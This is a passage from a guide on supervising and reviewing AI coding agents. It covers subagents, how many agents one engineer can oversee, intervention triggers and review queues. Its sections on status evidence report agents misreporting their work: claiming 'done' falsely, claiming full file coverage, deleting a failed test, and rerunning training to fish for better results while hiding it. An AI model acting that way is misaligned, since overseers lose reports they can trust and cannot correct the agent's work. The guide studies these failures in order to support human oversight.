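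*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. OpenAI's agent Codex built whole programs and libraries, and could either work alone or start up to 20 subagents to take on parts of the job and report back. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better. Subagents didn't reliably save time either. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they cut the average run from 27 to 19 minutes on one set of tasks and made no difference on the other.

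The gain from subagents was larger on hard tasks, apparently because a single agent stopped too early. In these tasks, agents had to rebuild a program that they could run but whose code they could not see. Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs, and every one ended right after one of the agent's own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents added 8.8 points for almost four times the cost. Telling a single agent to examine the original program thoroughly first added 6.7 points for one and a half times the cost. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, subagents added only 2.8 points, because the single agent already worked longer before it stopped.

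In runs of many hours, dividing the work sometimes made a real difference to the code. On one program, a single agent put 7,728 lines into one file, while the team spread its code over 22 files and scored clearly higher, even at equal cost. The team did worse on a compiler, partly because its main agent added an error check that rejected every program with an import line. The agent then ran 27 checks of its own, but none included an import line.

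In an extra test, the team also had failures because no agent was responsible for connecting two parts of the program. The team built an interpreter for the programming language Lua, and the main agent gave each of the nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two libraries needed access to the interpreter's internal record of which functions were running, but no agent provided it. This omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that a single agent passed and the team failed.

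For most features, an engineer should start with one agent and tell it how to check its work. Several agents make sense when she has several separate jobs, or when a large job has parts that meet at a few well-defined points and she values speed or a small gain in quality more than the cost. If two changes affect the same function, one agent should make both, or two agents should take turns. When an agent has been reworking the same code for hours, restarting it with an empty context may help as much as adding more agents. Lyu and colleagues found that fresh sessions made faster early progress than resumed ones in all their comparisons.

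### How many agents one engineer can supervise

Even if the jobs are entirely separate, somebody has to answer the agents' questions and look at what they produce. Researchers who study people controlling several robots have a formula for this limit, which they call fan-out:

*number of agents = (unattended time ÷ attention time) + 1*

Unattended time is how long an agent can work usefully before it needs a person, and attention time is how long the person then spends on it. Suppose an agent at the shop works for 40 minutes and then needs 8 minutes of the engineer's time. While it works, she can attend to five others for 8 minutes each, so she can run six agents. If each agent needs 20 minutes of attention, she can attend to only two others, so she can run three.

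Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive the formula slightly differently, from the share of a person's time that each agent takes up. An agent that works for 40 minutes and then needs 8 minutes of attention takes up 8 minutes in every 48, or a sixth of the engineer's time, so six such agents take up all of it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, state the formula in the form above and call the result an upper bound.

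Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* leaves out the "plus one" and divides the time a robot is active by the time a person spends on it. The two formulas agree if the robot keeps moving while the person steers it, as a car does. But a coding agent usually stops while the engineer reads its output and decides what to do next. In the first example, she can therefore look after six agents, but on average only five are working, because one is always waiting for her to finish with it.

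Olsen and Wood tested their version by having people race to search simulated mazes with up to 18 robots. Players kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when they used the simplest kind, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.1. Better coding agents and easier work should likewise raise the number of agents an engineer can supervise.

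But the formula leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Switching.** The engineer has to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes 4 minutes each time, attention time rises from 8 minutes to 12 and the answer falls from six agents to four. Olsen and Wood expect this cost to grow with the number of robots, since there are more to watch and choose between.
- **Other work.** Six agents would fill every minute of her day. If meetings and writing specs take half of it, she can run three.
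- **Uneven timing.** Agents don't stop at neat intervals. If three need her at once, two have to wait, so she needs some slack.
- **Trust.** Olsen and Wood first measured how long robots could run alone and got figures that were too high. People stepped in earlier because they saw a dead end coming or doubted that the robot could cope. An engineer should measure how long she actually leaves an agent alone, whatever its vendor claims.
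- **Dependence.** Crandall and colleagues derived the limit for identical robots whose work does not affect one another. Agents that share a codebase can break each other's work, and the repairs take attention too.
- **A shortage of work.** Extra robots are useless when there are only two targets to find. Likewise, if only three tasks are ready, a fourth agent has nothing useful to do.

Agents also differ in how often they need help. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues require each robot to be able to work unattended for long enough that the person can deal with all the others. If one of four coding agents stops for help every 10 minutes and the other three need 8 minutes of attention each, the first may have to wait while the person managing them spends 24 minutes on the others. That person might do better to give the first agent clearer instructions or stop using it.

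To apply the formula, the engineer can record, over a few days, how long each agent runs before it stops or she steps in, and how long she then spends on it. Attention time has to include reading the pull request, which may take longer than everything else combined. If the formula gives six agents based on the averages, four would be a sensible number to start with.

The formula also helps in judging the large numbers of agents that companies report. If 50 agents like those at Kiro each needed 8 minutes of attention, each would have to run unattended for about six and a half hours, unless other agents did most of the supervising. At Anthropic, 80% of the time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. This suggests that many employees had more sessions open than they could attend to, although some may just have left finished sessions open. Cursor avoided the limit during its runs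 because nobody could steer them. Lin could only stop a run, so the attention went into the instructions beforehand and the result afterwards.

### Where Brooks's law applies

Managers have long known that doubling a team does not halve the time a project takes. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, went further: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." New people have to learn the system, which takes up the time of those who already know it. The manager has to divide the work again, and more people have to keep each other informed. Some tasks cannot be divided at all.

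A new developer may need weeks and many conversations to learn the system, while an agent can read the relevant files in minutes without interrupting anybody. But the agent has to read them again on every run, and it misses anything that nobody has written down.

The amount of communication depends on how the team organises its agents. If every member has to keep in touch with every other, a group of *n* has *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 10 for five people and 190 for twenty. Cursor's equal agents had a similar problem, since each had to keep track of all the others. In Cursor's final design, twenty workers under one planner need only twenty connections. This works only if the planner has divided the tasks well, because workers that never talk to each other can't discover that they have made different assumptions.

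Brooks's other two points apply to agents almost unchanged. Somebody still has to divide the remaining work, and late in a project much of it may be joining parts together and finding faults that involve several of them. Parallel agents do worst at this kind of work. If the returns feature is due on Friday and the refund still fails on Thursday, three more agents looking for the fault could each change the same payment code. The engineer would then have to compare three repairs as well as understand the original problem.

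A manager can't easily dismiss four developers a day after hiring them for a late project, but an engineer can stop four agents at once and throw away their branches. This advantage lets her try several agents on work that divides cleanly. If the extra agents don't help, she can go back to one, having lost some money and the time she spent supervising them.

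## Following work in progress and deciding when to step in

An engineer can stop an agent in seconds and discard its branch, but first she has to notice that something is wrong. She can ask the agent how the work is going, as she would ask a colleague, but the records the work leaves behind are better evidence than the agent's confident, detailed answer.

### What can replace a spoken status report

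The table ranks these records by how much they depend on the agent's own account, from least to most. The ranking is a synthesis based on who or what produces each record.

| Record | Where it comes from | Dependence on the agent's word |
|---|---|---|
| Repository events, such as commits, changed files and new packages | Git | Almost none, apart from the commit messages |
| Results of the team's own tests, run on the team's server | The server | Little, if the agent can't edit the tests |
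| Results of tests that the agent wrote | The agent's code, run by the harness | Some, because the tests share the agent's reading of the spec |
| Decision log | The agent, during the run | Most, though a person can compare the entries with the code |
| Handoff note | The agent, after the run | Nearly all |

The engineer at the online shop can learn from Git alone that a branch has six commits, touches three files and has not changed for 40 minutes. PFF's tickets moved when a pull request opened or merged, so they relied on the same kind of evidence. She can use it to see what changed, but not to judge whether the change is right.

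Test results are weak evidence that the code works if the agent wrote the tests. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software over several stages, also ran hidden tests on each stage. The hidden-test pass rate averaged 52.9% when the agent's last test run had passed and 47.9% when it had failed. Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to check for. In Leth (2026), *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't*, a developer recalls a new safety check that made one operation 22 times slower. The tests were meant to check only whether results were correct, and the slowdown was discovered because one of them happened to have a time limit.

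A decision log is a file in which the agent records each choice as it makes it, with the reason. For the export email, one entry might be "Download link expires after 7 days; the spec gives no limit." The engineer can compare the entry with the code in a minute, but the reasons are harder to check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer who estimated that an agent is wrong about why it did something 10% of the time, and sounds just as confident as when it is right.

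The handoff note is still worth reading, because it may include concerns that appear nowhere else. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which gave four agents the same rules file, describes a run in which OpenAI's Codex began its closing message by saying it had implemented both functions. Later in the message, Codex admitted that its own tests had failed because a package was missing. The code did not pass the hidden test. An engineer short of time should look for such admissions first.

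### Why "done" is weak evidence

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the logs of the work. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported. In a separate set of 339 such claims, all from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

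Most of these agents had done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request still had conflicts. Another pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. Fixing a typical problem took three more messages from the user and about six minutes of the agent's time, not counting the user's own reading and thinking time.

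Severe cases are much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, found them in about 2% of 8,600 sessions, some from the same public dataset Yang and colleagues used. In one, the agent marked a set of tests as converted after deleting one it had failed to convert. The two figures are compatible because a report can easily contain one unsupported claim without seriously misrepresenting the work.

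Agents also overstate how much they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to describe the scope of their review. In 68% of runs, the agent did not open every file it was supposed to review, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 80% claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

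The problem also occurs in research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a study in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training language models, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain of a recent human method, and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both then repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described this in its log as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

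Both write-ups also described at length methods that did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. This was one research task rather than ordinary programming, but a coding agent could mislead in the same way by rerunning an unreliable test until it passed and reporting only the pass.

Training may be partly to blame. Yang and colleagues point out that model developers can reward finished tasks and correct code more easily than accurate reports. Whatever the cause, a team shouldn't let the agent that did the work be the only judge of whether it is finished. In *AI Agents Lie About Being Done*, Hinshelwood (2026) describes an agent that reported every task complete with half the tests missing, and explains that this happened because the agent was the only judge of its own work.

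Another agent can help if it has the log and is told what to look for. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in the same reports, and it caught 60% of them. With a list of common problems, such as crediting a result to the wrong version, it caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms. The same team defined the problems and labelled the reports, so the agent may do less well elsewhere.

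The software an agent builds can have the same fault as its reports. Leth's website had a feature that notified search engines of changed pages and reported how many pages it had submitted. It counted attempts, and the service had rejected them all. If an agent builds the team's status board, somebody should check that it counts results rather than attempts.

### How developers keep an eye on agents

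Two field studies suggest that developers rarely watch an agent for long. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight:

- **Control in advance:** setting limits before a task starts, for instance by listing things the agent may never delete.
- **Joint planning:** working out the plan with the agent and splitting the task into small pieces.
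- **Live monitoring:** watching the agent's actions or reasoning as it works, and stopping it if necessary.
- **Review afterwards:** reading the code, running tests and asking for corrections.

The developers talked most about review and rarely monitored agents live. Most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning as it worked. Some took an unusually long run or conversation as a sign of trouble, and one had noticed agents doing "random things" after 30 minutes to an hour. An agent that had gone wrong often stayed wrong after a correction, so one developer would stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

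Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which sells coding agents, and so did the interviewers. The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the four forms follow that order. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so there was less to monitor than in an overnight run.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work with their usual agents on tasks from their own projects, for about 40 minutes each. The developers thought aloud and then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agents. The researchers compared these with an older model by Sheridan, who studied how people supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. In that model, the supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result.

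The new model has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand and update assets. Teaching now comes after review, when the developer tells the agent what to change or decides that a manual fix is quicker. It no longer comes straight after planning because the written plan already serves as the agent's instructions. The developer records what they learn in assets such as standing instructions, which later agents can read. Waiting is a separate stage because developers turned their attention elsewhere. Some supervised another agent, and one sometimes watched YouTube.

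Park and colleagues then used the model to study 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. In the first 30 they analysed, 366 of 1,114 relevant excerpts were about review and only 73 were about monitoring. Some of the most practical ideas for stepping in also come from these discussions. In the observational study, the tasks were short, and the developers had seen Sheridan's model before drawing their own diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew. Neither study tested whether any way of supervising agents leads to better software.

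### Five triggers for stepping in

If people don't watch continuously, software has to alert them when they need to look. The engineer can set limits along with the spec and have the harness check them. The middle column lists limits she might choose for the export email.

| Trigger | Limit for the export email | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New package, database table or outside service | None allowed | Synthesis; some developers already ban particular libraries in advance (Dhanorkar and colleagues) |
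| Change outside the agreed files | Only the export code, the email code and their tests | A developer's practice (Park and colleagues) |
| Change far larger than expected | 300 lines, where she expects 100 | Synthesis |
| Repeated failure | The same test fails three times in a row | Developers set up monitors for stuck agents (Park and colleagues); the number is synthesis |
| Spent budget | 60 minutes or $5 | Developers treat long runs as a warning (Dhanorkar and colleagues); the fixed limit is synthesis |

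Rules marked "synthesis" in the last column are inferences from what tends to go wrong, and nobody has tested them in this form.

A new package or table often means that the job has changed, and it was one of the first visible signs of the notification service. The file limit follows a rule that one developer on Reddit writes down before each run: "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes."

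The size limit needs to be more than twice the expected size. Agents typically change more than twice as many lines as developers do, so a lower limit would set off alerts on ordinary runs. Limits on time and money are cruder, but they also catch an agent that has stalled without producing errors.

The harness should enforce these limits, because an agent may forget written instructions or give them less weight as its context fills. Many harnesses support hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at a fixed point, such as after every edit. One developer wrote on Reddit that "a hook is code; it fires every time". Another developer used a hook to run the most relevant test after each edit, so the agent learned of a mistake before building on it.

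When a run reaches a limit, the harness should pause it and alert somebody. One developer in Park and colleagues' sample did this with a program that passed messages between two agents and froze whenever anything odd happened. At night the alert can wait until morning, since an idle agent is a much smaller problem than a tired engineer. Hinshelwood advises recording a stopped run as stopped, so that nobody mistakes it for a finished one.

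### The triggers in one run

Suppose the engineer starts the agent on the export email at 10:00 with the limits in the table. At 10:14 the agent edits a settings file that isn't on the list, and a hook pauses it. The edit is two lines long and sends test emails to a dummy inbox. She adds the file to the list and lets the agent continue. Handling the false alarm took her two minutes.

At 10:31 the agent adds a package for running background jobs and explains in its decision log that the shop should retry any email that fails. The change is only 140 lines so far and every test passes, so the package is the only sign that the agent is building a retry queue. She doesn't want one, so she stops the run, goes back to the last commit before the package and adds a sentence to the spec: "If the email fails, record the error and do not retry." Then she starts a fresh run, because correcting the old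 one might not work. This takes her eight minutes. If the original run had started at ten in the evening with no limits, she would have found a retry queue and a preferences page in the morning.

The second run finishes at 11:10 without setting off any alerts. According to the handoff note, the email works and all tests pass. Before the final review, she checks that the commits are on the right branch, then finds that the server tested the commit before the agent's last edit. She runs the tests again, and one fails because customers now get an email even when their export has failed. She sends the agent the name of that test.

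None of the triggers could have caught this mistake. They detect work that is larger than she expected or of a different kind, but a small change in the right file can still be wrong. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, although the page was still requesting only 100.

### Groth's orchestrator and its status labels

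An engineer with many runs in progress also needs one place to see them all. Groth (2026) describes building one in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*. Groth works alone at Cindori, which makes Mac applications. He used to keep several agent conversations open, copy bug reports from one to another and try to remember which agent was changing which part of the code.

From the end of August 2026, Groth gave each project an orchestrator, an agent that coordinates the others and writes no code itself. It starts a separate conversation for each piece of work, brings the agents' questions to him and keeps a pinned list of priorities on GitHub. At first, every conversation title included a coloured label. Green meant that a pull request was ready for his decision, yellow that the agent needed his input, and red that it was stuck.

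He later dropped the labels because the Claude app already shows the state of each conversation. The app may also be more reliable because it can directly track whether a conversation is running or waiting. The agents probably set the labels themselves, so a red one would have appeared only when an agent detected that it was stuck.

By October, each product and each area such as marketing had an orchestrator, and another orchestrator coordinated them all. The top orchestrator keeps a list of open work across the company, follows up on stalled work and sends Groth a digest every morning of what needs his attention. This saves him from checking a dozen conversations, but the digest summarizes other agents' reports. Smyth and colleagues point out that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A safer digest would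 link each finished item to its pull request and test results.

Backdrop gained 2,028 commits in two weeks, more than in the previous five years, although Groth had often worked for a day or more between commits before then. Sensei merged 662 pull requests in five days. Over ten-hour days, that is one every four and a half minutes, so he can hardly have read them all. A fresh agent reviews changes before they merge. At this pace, Groth knows about most of the work only from what his agents tell him.

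### The cost of stepping in and the cost of waiting

Every alert interrupts the engineer's other work. If she needs 5 minutes to deal with one, and catching a real problem early saves her 90 minutes, the alerts are worth having if more than one in 18 is real. If far fewer are real, she will start dismissing them unread, like the practitioner who pressed "Enter" at every request for confirmation.

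Waiting to step in does more harm when more work is at risk, and still more if the next task builds on the mistake. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, using ten models and 280 chains of 20 requests based on the histories of real Python projects. Each request began in a new conversation, with the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agents never saw the results.

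On average, the agents finished 51% of the chains with every test passing, and 39% without any mistake along the way. These figures are less alarming than they look, because even an agent that gets 95% of single requests right, the average here, would get 20 in a row right only 36% of the time. Unnoticed mistakes are more worrying, because the next request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request did when it started from the developers' own code.

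Even a very short message helped. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agents only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the work. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it would have on correct code. But the repairs also broke some working tests, and the share of chains in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 points.

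In tests with two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message, and no round after the fourth added more than three points. This offers some support for stopping an agent after a few failures instead of letting it keep trying.

Occasional false alarms did little harm to the code. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one in ten correct submissions at random, completion fell by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit.

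Cuadron and Gupta work at Amazon, which sells coding agents, and their hidden tests were much more reliable than an engineer's suspicion would be. They also stepped in only between requests, so the evidence is strongest for checking work just before another agent builds on it. The case for interrupting a run halfway is weaker, and an engineer should probably do it only when the agent is heading toward a change that would be hard to undo, such as a new database table that other features will use.

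A team can set limits for agents that would be intolerable for people. A manager who checks on a developer breaks her concentration, and if he asked about every file she opened, she would rightly feel that he didn't trust her. A paused agent keeps its whole context and has no feelings to hurt, so almost all of the burden falls on the person who gets the alert.

A human developer needs much less checking than a coding agent, and her manager knows from earlier projects what she means by "nearly done". If he explains a change of direction halfway through a task, she can adjust without forgetting her earlier work and starting again.

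## Reviewing and accepting finished work

A coding agent's run usually ends in a pull request, and someone has to decide whether to merge it. Agents can open pull requests much faster than people can read them, so a team also has to decide which ones a person should review.

### Why review becomes the limit

Suppose a team of three engineers gets 60 pull requests a day from its agents. Each engineer can review nine a day, so the team can review 27, and the backlog grows by 33 a day. After a five-day week, 165 pull requests are waiting. Clearing them would take the team more than six days, even if the agents opened no new ones.

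Cutting arrivals to just under 27 a day would stop this growth, but the waits could still be long. The basic formula for a queue is:

*average time in system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)*

Here, time in system runs from the moment an agent opens a pull request to the end of its review.

| Arrivals per day, with a capacity of 27 | Average time in system | In eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1/9 of a day | 53 minutes |
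| 24 | 1/3 of a day | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 26 | 1 day | 8 hours |

Going from 24 to 26 pull requests a day triples the wait, because reviewers near full load have almost no spare time to catch up after a busy morning or a difficult review. The formula assumes that pull requests arrive at random and review times vary a lot. It also treats the three engineers as one very fast reviewer. Treating them as three separate reviewers adds 20 to 25 minutes to each figure. At 60 arrivals a day, the formula doesn't apply and the wait keeps growing.

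*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of this at a real company. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. By these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, and the number that nobody reviewed still rose about ninefold. Reviews also became thinner, as the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

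Reverts and follow-up fixes did not become more common. This is good evidence that quality did not drop suddenly, but weaker evidence against slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to change each month.

Senior technologists at a retreat in Switzerland in June 2026 also concluded that verification had replaced writing code as the bottleneck. *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), an account of the event by the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that nobody in the room could cite data on how many defects manual review catches. Such data may exist, since the group was not searching the research. But a team that doesn't know how many defects its own reviewers catch cannot tell what it would lose by reviewing less. It could find out by planting a few known faults in pull requests and counting how many the reviewers notice.

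### Reviewing without an author to ask

A reviewer who finds something odd in a colleague's change can ask why it is there. The answer may reveal a mistake or a good reason the reviewer didn't know about. An agent will also answer, but if the context from the original session is gone, a new session can only suggest a plausible reason based on the code and records.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed what practitioners had written about AI and code review in articles and on Reddit. Many said that reviewing an agent's code took longer because they first had to work out what the code was meant to do. A good spec and decision log save some of this work.

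Practitioners also found that tidy code from agents can mislead reviewers. Clumsy names in a colleague's code can be a sign of hurried thinking, but an agent often writes neatly even when it has misunderstood the task. One practitioner warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". These are opinions, which a language model helped to sort, and Agarwal, Miller and colleagues present their conclusions as hypotheses to test.

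When a reviewer skims an agent's change, possibly nobody understands it, whereas a colleague would still understand a change they had written. The reviewer also loses a chance to teach, because a junior developer would remember a comment next month, but an agent only uses it to correct one pull request.

The engineer at the shop can review the download button more effectively by starting with the worst thing that could happen, which is one customer seeing another's orders. She finds the line that selects the orders, checks that it uses the logged-in customer's account, and tries the button with two test accounts. Next she looks for tests that the agent changed or deleted. She reads the rest last, because a mistake there would probably do less harm.

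### How agents' pull requests have fared

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened in public GitHub projects. The projects merged 71.5% of them, but OpenAI's Codex raised that average considerably. Codex opened almost two thirds of the pull requests, and projects merged 82.6% of those, compared with 51% for the other four agents together. Merge rates also varied by task, from 84% for documentation changes to 64% for bug fixes and 55% for changes meant to make software faster.

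Ehsani and colleagues also examined why 600 pull requests were rejected. In 228 cases (38%, though their summary calls it a majority), no person had engaged meaningfully with the pull request. Another 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed the project's tests or builds. Reviewers rejected only 34 because the code was wrong or incomplete. A rejection is therefore often a sign that nobody wanted the change or had time for it.

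A merge can be equally uninformative. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests had merged within six minutes of being opened. Some developers may have checked the code before opening the pull request, but few can have checked it after that. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that, in the projects most willing to accept agents' work, 97% of the merged Codex performance fixes it examined had no third-party review. Such fixes are easy to get wrong without measurements.

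Whether agents' changes are merged more often than people's can depend on the method of comparison. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at files that set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of the agent changes that did not disclose the agent, compared with 78.9% of human changes. But within the same project, and allowing for size and date, these agent changes were merged 4 percentage points less often than human ones, and those that disclosed the agent were merged 10 points less often. The results apparently reversed because the agents had done more of their work in lenient projects.

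Studies also disagree about whether people are reviewing agents' work more or less. In the projects that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues tracked, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same share as for human pull requests. However, in 40% of cases the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts only reviews by someone other than the developer. By that measure, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often, by a median of 8 percentage points, and reviewed fewer than 30% of those from developers running fleets of agents. Both results make sense if developers now check their own agents' work but seldom have anyone else review it. A developer who wrote an ambiguous spec may well read the code with the same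 misunderstanding.

At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author, but they did not need more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis, of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds. The extra time per change seems modest compared with the effect of having three times as many changes.

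The evidence on later defects is mixed. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found that 3.7% of agents' merged changes needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.4. In about 70% of cases, the agent that made the change also wrote the fix.

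Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used the same collection of pull requests and got a result more favourable to Codex. Projects appeared to revert 6.1% of Codex's changes within 90 days, compared with 14.5% of changes by the agent Devin and 11.5% of those by people. But Kraishan counted any commit labelled as a revert that touched the change's main file, so some of these commits may have undone other work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, of the five agents they studied, Codex had the highest rate of confirmed fixes to its changes. Their result is the better guide to defects because they checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change.

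Both studies end in July 2025, and newer agents may well do better. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes for faults and found that most of the differences between agents disappeared after adjusting for the size of the change. That result probably still holds, so asking agents for smaller pull requests may improve quality more than switching agents.

### When people read every change

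A team can respond to the growing review queue by still having people read every change. Sev (2026), in *More Code, More Chaos*, describes an engineering team whose members still review one another's pull requests after seven months of using Claude. Three engineers used to work on one feature, so each understood what the others were doing. Now they may work on three separate features, so reviewers must first learn a feature they don't know. Sev has found no real solution, though the engineers like an AI reviewer that adds context from the team's tickets.

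Amazon's retail business moved towards this approach after a series of outages, some linked to AI coding tools. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. This means experienced engineers check risky code, but it also leaves fewer people who can review. If only one of the three engineers in the invented team were senior, its review capacity would drop from 27 to nine.

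Review usually fails by becoming a formality. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues quote a practitioner who describes an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review per sprint. In a two-week sprint, that allows 24 minutes for each if the engineer does nothing else. A team can read everything only if it limits how much its agents produce, for example by starting no new runs while ten pull requests are waiting.

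### When people read only the risky changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves code changes that look safe. Meta uses it to handle a growing volume of code. Each of its developers submits 51% more changes than a year ago, and each change contains about twice as much code.

An agent's change has to pass several gates before it can merge without human review:

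- Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code covered by financial reporting law.
- A statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Only the safest 20% of changes pass, or the safest 50% if they come from a type of task with a good record.
- A language model reads the code. It must classify every edit as a safe kind, such as removing unused code, and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

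Approved changes then wait a while so a person can still object. Meta also caps how many changes from each type of task can be merged in a day. A type of task qualifies only after 60 days without causing an incident.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had a third the revert rate and a fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. These low rates are less impressive because RADAR is designed to pick out safe changes. Adams and colleagues also report that it cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The 35% cut they report for time in review is more believable.

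The risk score is the weak point. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so the other 40% would be among the changes that look safe. Meta can train such a model on years of incidents, but a small team has to rely on simple rules. The shop might require a person to read any change that touches payments, logins, customer data or the database. A person should also read changes to existing tests, because an agent can make faulty code pass by weakening a test.

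Such rules help with the queue only if they remove enough work from it. The hypothetical team would have to keep 36 of its 60 daily pull requests away from human reviewers to get the average time down to 2 hours 40 minutes. If it kept only 34 away, the average would be a full day.

### When agents review agents

Conor Bronsdon, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *My Robot Army* (2026) that most developers should stop reading code. Bronsdon says that reading diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed, slows down both developers and their agents, and that developers would do better to define tasks and make the difficult decisions. Bronsdon makes an exception for critical software, where failure could kill people.

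In Bronsdon's process, the agent that writes a change first runs the automated checks. Agents built on models from other companies then review it. A "team lead" agent verifies their findings, reruns everything on the final version and decides whether it is ready. Bronsdon hears only about decisions that need human judgement. The process requires clear limits on how many times the review loop can repeat, and reviewers that give evidence for their objections.

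Having a different company's model review the code is supposed to catch mistakes that two copies of one model would share. Whether it works seems to depend on which model writes the code and which reviews it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming-contest problems. The table shows how many of the final programs passed.

| Model that wrote the program | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed it | GPT-5.5 reviewed it |
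|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5's programs helped a lot, but Claude working alone did slightly better at about half the cost. The reviewers in this test could not run code, and they rewrote programs directly instead of reporting problems. Bronsdon's rule that findings need evidence would probably prevent some of the damage.

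Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater among larger and more accurate models, the ones a team would want to use.

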